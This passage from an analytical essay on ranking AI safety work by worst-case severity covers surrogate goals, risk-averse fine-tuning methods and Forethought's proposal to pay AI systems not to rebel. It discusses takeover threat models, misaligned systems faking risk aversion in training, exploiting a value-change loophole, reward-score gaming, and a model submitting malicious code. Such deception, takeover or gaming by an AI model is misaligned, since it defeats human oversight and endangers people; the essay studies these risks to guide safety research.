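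That result assumes the parties commit at the same time and can verify what each would have done in other circumstances. DiGiovanni now thinks one of the paper's algorithms needs reworking because it offers a fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but worries that people or early systems will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone, the system could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni would add an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult anyone.

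Negotiation might also limit the damage after alignment has failed. *Agenda: Infrastructure for Trading with Partially Misaligned AIs* considers a system that could almost certainly seize power but offers people 0.1% of the reachable universe to avoid a fight. If people had a 0.01% chance of winning, the offer would be worth ten times as much to them as fighting. But a system that cared only about its expected share would not make the offer, because it would get 99.99% on average by fighting and only 99.9% from the deal. To prefer the deal, a system would need to expect a destructive fight or be averse to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training systems to be risk-averse.

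### Preparing for disasters

Less exotic failures call for ordinary emergency planning. In *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety*, Maharaj argues that some AI disasters are now unavoidable and recommends AI-free physical and online spaces, more varied decision-makers, human backups for automated services, warning systems, drills and quarantine procedures. These measures can work at every scale, from a household to a country.

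Maharaj points out that an off switch for an AI system may be useless in practice without trained staff who can take over the system's work. Nobody will want to switch off a system that runs a hospital's records or a city's water supply if there is no other way to do the work.

In the running example, suppose preparation halves the loss from a contained failure, from 10 to 5, and contains a tenth of the failures that would have led to extinction. Expected loss drops by 1.9, from 16.5 to 14.6, about half the reduction from Programme B. But expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases remains 550, because the suffering-heavy future is as likely as before and extinction is still likely enough to make up the rest of that 1%. Preparation is therefore nearly useless to someone concerned only with the very worst outcomes, even though it is a good choice for making most failures milder.

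### How priorities change

The table gives a rough ranking, with the suffering-heavy future as the outcome to make less likely or less severe in the last column.

| Work | Priority for making failure rarer | Priority for the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Making systems reliably pursue the intended goals | Highest | High, if it prevents near misses |
| Giving systems a fuller account of human values | High | Low or negative while near misses remain likely |
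| Preventing reversed goals and labels | Medium | Highest |
| Preventing spite, sadism and punitiveness | Medium | Highest |
| Inoculation prompting | High | High |
| Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements | Low | High |
| Emergency preparation | Low | Low, though useful for milder failures |

Research on surrogate goals gains the most priority when safety work is ranked by the severity of failures instead of their number. Surrogate goals don't make a system any more likely to do what its designers intend, so someone counting failures has little reason to fund them. Work on malicious traits also gains priority, because someone counting failures would treat a sadistic system and an indifferent one that kills everybody as one failure each, even though the sadistic one could cause a worse outcome.

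Ranking safety work by the severity of the worst outcomes most clearly lowers the priority of work that teaches systems more about what people value without making them more reliable, because that work makes near misses more likely. Yudkowsky's advice to keep early systems ignorant of what is worse than death is consistent with this ranking.

Inoculation prompting and work on reliability serve both aims. A funder with little confidence in any estimate of the worst outcomes could reasonably start with them.

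### Whether this work is easier

Gloor and Baumann both thought that avoiding a few terrible outcomes should be easier than achieving a good one. In the running example, a small difference in difficulty would be enough to change the choice. Programme A reduces expected loss by 4.0 and Programme B by 3.6, so the two are equally good if A has a 45% chance of success and B has a 50% chance.

The evidence for the claim is mixed. Inoculation prompting takes little work, since it consists of adding a sentence to the training data. But it suppresses a trait without removing it, and nobody knows whether it would restrain a system powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

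Surrogate goals look harder to implement than the claim suggests. Developers must make a system care about something arbitrary, to just the right degree and only when someone makes a threat, and then prove to a suspicious opponent that it does. Developers who could do all that would have solved a large part of alignment. Baumann does not count a surrogate goal in an aligned system as a fail-safe measure, because it protects a working system instead of limiting the damage when a system fails.

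### Whether it is more neglected

Baumann predicted that commercial pressure would eventually draw many people into alignment, because companies want systems that follow instructions, but that precautions against s-risks would never become mainstream. The prediction about s-risks has held up well for work on bargaining between AI systems. Oesterheld and colleagues knew of no experiments on surrogate goals before their own. The Center on Long-Term Risk, one of the few organisations working on surrogate goals, was trying to raise $400,000 for its 2026 plans, which included hiring one to three empirical researchers.

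Baumann's argument has held up less well for malicious traits. OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the research on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic found that inoculation prompting also prevents the misalignment that models develop after learning to cheat on their tasks. Companies have a commercial reason to do this work, because customers don't want a chatbot that threatens them, as Microsoft's Bing Chat briefly did. Extra money for it may therefore achieve less than the argument implies.

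A field can also be neglected because the problem will solve itself. If, for example, there is a 90% chance that advanced systems will adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, research to promote them can matter only in the other 10%. DiGiovanni gives no such figure, but thinks the stakes are high enough to justify the work even though it may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Whether it is compatible with alignment

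Gloor described fail-safe measures as at worst "unobjectionable" to nearly everyone, and Baumann expected few serious trade-offs. That is plausible for most of the work described here. Hardly anyone would object to removing sadism from an AI system, however they weigh happiness against suffering.

DiGiovanni's proposal to let a system change its values when it can't consult people would create a loophole in a rule against changing values, and a misaligned system might falsely claim that it couldn't consult anyone. DiGiovanni considers the added risk minimal, but that depends on how well developers can define a surrogate goal and verify that nobody is available to consult.

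Gloor's worry about easily satisfied systems conflicts more directly with other safety work. Forethought wants AI systems to gain less and less from additional resources, so that people can pay them not to rebel. Gloor would expect such systems to have more resources to spare for simulations that might contain suffering. A funder has to judge whether rebellion or these simulations are the greater danger, and there is hardly any evidence about the second.

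The opposite objection is that the two kinds of work aren't worth separating because the same techniques serve both. Gloor conceded in the comments on *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* that if most of the expected harm came from ordinary misaligned systems, people who want to prevent s-risks should work on the top priorities in alignment.

The objection is largely right about techniques. Researchers who train a model not to be spiteful use the same methods as those who train it not to lie. One of Baumann's proposals also builds on an existing method, in which one group of AI systems argues for a plan and another looks for flaws in it. Baumann would add a third group whose only job is to show that the plan could cause vast suffering, because otherwise no group would be looking specifically for that outcome.

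Surrogate goals are the best counterexample. Developers would probably use ordinary training methods to give an AI system a surrogate goal, but they could perfect those methods without coming up with the idea of burning money as a substitute for hurting Bob. Without a surrogate goal, even an AI system that served Bob perfectly would be vulnerable to Alice's threat, and he would still lose $1,000 if it refused.

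## Training models to avoid their own worst behaviour

Tail measures can guide model training as well as the choice between safety programmes. Developers usually train language models to get a high average score from a reward model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019. A model can have a high average despite giving a few terrible responses, so risk-averse training concentrates on those responses.

### From the average to the worst share

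Let R be the reward for a response, after the usual penalty for straying too far from the original model. The objectives are:

- Standard training: maximise E[R]
- Risk-averse training: maximise E[R | R is in the worst share s of rewards]

The risk-averse objective is expected shortfall, applied to low rewards instead of large losses. Machine-learning researchers usually call it conditional value at risk (CVaR).

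For example, suppose model X gets a reward of 10 for nine responses out of ten and −20 for the other, while model Y always gets 6. Standard training favours X because its average reward is higher, 7 against 6. Over the worst 10% of responses, however, X averages −20 and Y still averages 6. X has the higher average only when more than the worst 75% of responses are counted.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025) introduced this objective into training from human feedback. In each round, the algorithm scores a batch of responses, keeps the worst share and makes each of those less likely in proportion to how far it falls below the threshold. With a batch of 100 and s at 10%, only ten responses affect the update, so a model trained this way from the start would learn little about what a good response looks like. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore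 started with a model already fine-tuned on acceptable text, used whole batches at first and gradually narrowed them to the worst responses.

In tests, GPT-2 and GPT-J, two early language models, had to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. The method did better than standard training, particularly on the most negative and toxic prompts.

### Constraining the whole distribution

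Some developers train separate models to score how helpful a response is and how harmful it is. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, maximises helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, so very harmless responses can still offset harmful ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions instead. Their method, RAD, ranks the harm scores of the new model and of a reference model from lowest to highest, then adds up the improvements:

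improvement = ∫ w(q) × max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q)) dq, with q running from 0 to 1

Q(q) is the value at risk of the harm scores at level q, and w(q) is the weight on that level. Training must achieve a minimum improvement, and it aims for stochastic dominance, which means the new model is at least as safe as the old one at every level q.

The formula doesn't guarantee this, because it ignores any point where the new model is worse. Suppose the reference model's four responses have harm scores of 0, 20, 30 and 40, and the new model's have 0, 0, 0 and 60. With equal weights, the improvement is (0 + 20 + 30 + 0)/4 = 12.5, which would satisfy the minimum of 10 used in the experiments even though the worst score has risen from 40 to 60. Putting all the weight on the worst quarter gives an improvement of 0, which falls below the minimum. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee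 depends on such setbacks disappearing, which they expect as training converges.

They trained a model with three billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B, using human comparisons from the BeaverTails dataset. The model that scored harm during training also judged the results:

| Method | Safe responses |
|---|---:|
| Initial fine-tuning only | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, weight near one quantile (VaR) | 88% |
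| RAD, weight on the tail (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, four other spectral weightings | 94–96% |

The CVaR version's worst responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's, but its average harm score was worse and its responses won fewer helpfulness comparisons. This is expected from an objective that rewards improvement only in the worst responses.

The advantage was also small on unfamiliar prompts. On HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with ties in the rest. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

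### An adjustable risk level

A medical assistant may need a smaller s than a tool for writing stories, and training a separate model for each use is expensive. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model whose users can choose s. A small network, which adds about 1% to the model's size, adjusts the model's parameters to suit the chosen s. Training uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula, and another network predicts the threshold.

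Liu and colleagues trained at levels from 10% to 90% and tested at levels in between. The table gives average scores (higher is better) for the worst 20% and worst 80% of responses from their main model, Pythia-70M.

| | 19 kinds of harm, worst 20% | Worst 80% | Film reviews, worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
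| Trained only on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model nearly matches the separate ones, including on a third benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts. But on the harm benchmark, training on the worst 10% works almost as well at both levels, so there is little need to adjust the model. The film reviews show more of a trade-off, although those scores varied by about 0.2 between runs. Neither result is much evidence about the worst 1% of responses, let alone rarer ones.

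### Controlling a tail that gets heavier

Training fixes a model's tendencies in advance, but users may later send it worse prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, control the tail with a filter that changes while people use the model. Conformal methods like this one adjust a threshold in response to observed errors, without assuming that future data will resemble past data. After each round, the filter:

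1. blocks every candidate response with a machine toxicity score above λ;
2. obtains a more trusted toxicity score, R, for the worst response that got through, or 0 if none did;
3. calculates a penalty, c + max(0, R − c)/0.15, where c is the current estimate of where the worst 15% begins;
4. lowers λ by 0.05 × (penalty − 0.1), or raises it if the result is negative, and updates c.

The target is an average toxicity of 0.1 in the worst 15% of rounds. If c is 0.05, a response with a toxicity of 0.5 has a penalty of 3.05 and lowers λ by 0.1475. A harmless response raises λ by only 0.0025, so it takes 59 harmless responses to undo the effect of the toxic one.

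Chen and colleagues tested this on responses from Llama 3.2-3B, using classifiers to produce both scores. They thickened the tail by choosing increasingly toxic responses, in one case with sudden jumps. The filter kept the tail average close to 0.1 in every setting, while a fixed filter, set using the first 1,000 samples, was far stricter than necessary.

They also prove that, whatever prompts arrive, any excess of the tail average over the target shrinks towards zero like 1/√T after T rounds. This can be very slow for rare events. With the constants in their proof, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.1 takes about 36,000 rounds for the worst 15% and about 690 million for the worst 1%. The filter converged much faster in the experiments, so the bound is probably loose. A more basic limitation is that the filter becomes stricter only after a harmful response has got through, which is too late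 if the harm is irreversible.

### What the scores leave out

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 responses, ten are insults with a toxicity score of 0.9, and one is a polite, accurate answer that helps someone poison a water supply, with a score of 0.01. The worst 1% by toxicity is the ten insults, so training could eliminate them all and leave the polite answer unchanged. If each insult does one unit of harm and the poisoning does a million, eliminating the insults reduces total harm by 0.001%. A toxicity classifier would also be unlikely to flag malicious code like the code that Claude Mythos 5 submitted to a real software project in July.

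Scores based on human judgements of harm, as in RAD, are better because people can consider what a response would help someone do. But the scoring model learns only which of two responses people consider worse. If A and B have harm scores a and b, the standard formula is:

P(people judge A worse than B) = eᵃ/(eᵃ + eᵇ)

If 99% of people judge A worse than B, the scores of A and B differ by ln 99, or about 4.6, whether A could kill two people or two million. So averaging these scores over the worst 1% does not measure average harm.

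Rare responses are a further problem, because training on the worst share s of responses multiplies the weight of any one response by at most 1/s. If s is 10%, the weight of a response that occurs once in a million rises from a millionth of the objective to a hundred-thousandth. Toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, so even a response that led to human extinction could add at most 0.00001 to the tail average, and it would add nothing if it never appeared in the training samples.

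Liu and colleagues' objective gives even less weight to rare, dangerous prompts. It takes the worst share of responses to each prompt and then averages over the prompts, so a prompt that makes up a millionth of the data gets a millionth of the weight, however bad the responses are.

A model can also improve its score without improving its response. One of Chaudhary and colleagues' prompts was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid. The risk-averse model continued by praising the acting and the story, which contradicted the review but scored 0.69. The standard model's continuation scored −1.50.

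### Paying AI systems not to rebel

An AI system that could seize power might do so because it has nothing to lose. In Forethought's report on risk-averse AI, Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose paying such systems to cooperate, and training them to prefer a small, fairly reliable payment to a gamble on taking over. Forethought distinguishes this from the training described above, which makes a model cautious about its training score rather than about money or computing power.

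The proposal uses constant absolute risk aversion, in which the utility of wealth w is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−aw)

If a is 0.01 per dollar, $100 has a utility of 0.63, $500 has a utility of 0.993, and no amount has a utility above 1. A system with this utility function values a 50% chance of $100 at about $38.

Suppose a risk-averse AI assigns a utility of 1 − e^(−0.01x) to having x dollars. If it rebels, it has a 50% chance of gaining practically unlimited wealth and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing, so rebellion has an expected utility of 0.5. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will pay it the x dollars they promised, so cooperation has an expected utility of 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). This is more than 0.5 when x is above 100 × ln 51, or about $393. Forethought calculates that a wage of about ten cents a day would be enough. A risk-neutral AI with the same doubts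 would cooperate only if it were promised more than 98% of the universe.

More generally, if p is the chance of a successful rebellion and q is the chance of payment:

x > (1/a) × ln(q/(q − p)), provided that q is greater than p

| Chance of successful rebellion | Chance of payment | Payment needed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 51% | $2 |
| 50% | 90% | $81 |
| 50% | 51% | $393 |
| 90% | 95% | $294 |
| 95% | 90% | No amount is enough |

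The proposal's main weakness is that a very powerful system may be more confident of taking over than of being paid. Forethought hopes to make deals with earlier, weaker systems, which could reveal their own misalignment and help people align later ones.

Too much risk aversion is also a problem. Suppose the system could also steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. When a is 0.01, stealing has an expected utility of 0.09, and cooperating for $394 is far better. When a is 1, stealing has an expected utility of 0.99 and cooperating only 0.51, so the system steals.

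Risk-averse systems could still be useful for risky work. Hedge funds reward cautious traders for taking risks with the fund's money, and Forethought suggests paying AI systems in a similar way. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* raises the concern that AI agents with reckless attitudes could be dangerous. This approach might also help with that, since the system would still be cautious about its own resources.

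Thoma and Wilkinson's argument that risk aversion fades over many choices does not apply to this utility function. A system with this function that would reject each of several independent gambles on its own would also reject them as a set.

### Whether models can learn this attitude

Current models are far less risk-averse than the proposal requires. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 would give up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes and about 15% at $10 million. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 10% and 24%. By comparison, a system with a risk-aversion coefficient *a* of 0.01 would accept a certain $70 in place of a coin flip for $10 million. Forethought also considers a system that is 10,000 times less risk-averse and would need $3.9 million not to rebel. Even that system would accept $693,000 in place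 of the coin flip, giving up 86% of its expected value.

Developers can train models only on small gambles, because they can't offer them a real chance to take over the world. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to be risk-averse at low stakes, and its risk aversion carried over only partially to astronomical stakes (*Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*).

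In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a character instead of giving worked answers. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" and trained four Qwen and Gemma models to behave as if these statements were always in their instructions. They then varied the test, for example by hiding the choice inside a larger task or replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". The best Qwen versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. For Gemma, direct training worked as well or better.

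The results also included some warning signs. The largest Gemma model was too cautious on every question near the point where it should have been indifferent, and all four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The tests used hypothetical choices, which are weak evidence about what a model would do if it had a real opportunity to rebel.

### The critics' case

A misaligned system could pretend to be risk-averse during training and wait for a better opportunity. Forethought accepts that this would defeat the proposal, but argues that risk aversion is simple enough for a model to learn before it can scheme. In an earlier experiment, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. The speed is encouraging, but a preference learned this easily may also be easy to remove.

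If a few hundred dollars can buy a system's cooperation, criminals or other AI systems could try to buy it too. Forethought replies that such a system cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. It would take a 51% chance of $394 from its developer over a 50% chance of the universe from an outsider. This preference protects developers only while the system trusts them more than anyone else, and developers may weaken that trust by testing models with fake offers.

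In a discussion of the proposal, a reader asked Forethought whether paying systems to reveal misalignment would reward them for becoming misaligned, much as a reward for former communists might encourage people to join the party. Forethought replied that developers would pay the system first, let it spend the money freely and infer its goals from what it bought.

Another objection is that risk-averse systems would not make the clumsy takeover attempts that might alert people to the danger. Forethought replied that systems could provide evidence of misalignment in exchange for payment, without the damage of a takeover attempt. A critic in another discussion of Forethought's proposal thought people would take a failed takeover much more seriously than a laboratory demonstration. The critic is probably right about public opinion, but that is a poor reason to want takeover attempts, because some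 would succeed.

### Effects on severity

Risk aversion mainly makes takeovers less likely, but it could make the remaining ones more severe on average. Suppose there are eleven equally likely scenarios, each with one takeover attempt. In ten of them, the system has an even chance of success, so five end in extinction, with a loss of 100, and five in a contained failure, with a loss of 10. In the eleventh, a system certain of success causes extinction. The average loss is 650/11, or about 59. If payments prevent the ten uncertain attempts, the average loss across all eleven scenarios falls to about 9. Paying the systems is clearly worthwhile, even though the average loss per failure rises from 59 to 100.

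Suppose risk aversion halved the chance of extinction in the running example and changed nothing else. Expected loss would fall from 16.5 to 11.75, a bigger improvement than Programme A's. Expected shortfall over the worst 1% would remain 550, as it does with emergency preparation.

It is unclear whether risk aversion would make the suffering-heavy future less likely. A risk-averse system has more reason to settle a conflict than to fight, but it may also be easier to threaten. When the risk-aversion parameter *a* is 0.01, losing $500 has a utility of −147, so a 1% chance of that loss outweighs a 99% chance of gaining the universe. Such a system would give in to most credible threats, so opponents would carry out fewer threats but have more reason to make them.

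If the system took over anyway, its first $461 would give it 99% of the utility it could ever have. It might leave most of the world to people, or use the spare resources for simulations that contain suffering, as Gloor feared.

The greatest danger comes from combining risk aversion with concern for human welfare. Forethought warns that a system that cared only about welfare and was this risk-averse about it might try to drive humanity extinct to avoid a tiny chance of something worse. This is Pettigrew's argument for hastening extinction, with an AI system in place of the donor. Paying the system would reduce the danger, because it could use its wages to make a catastrophe slightly less bad. If it expected this to work in 90% of catastrophes, it would still follow instructions that made catastrophe up to about ten times as likely, but not ones that made it a thousand times as likely. Forethought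 therefore advises companies not to give risk-averse systems the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.
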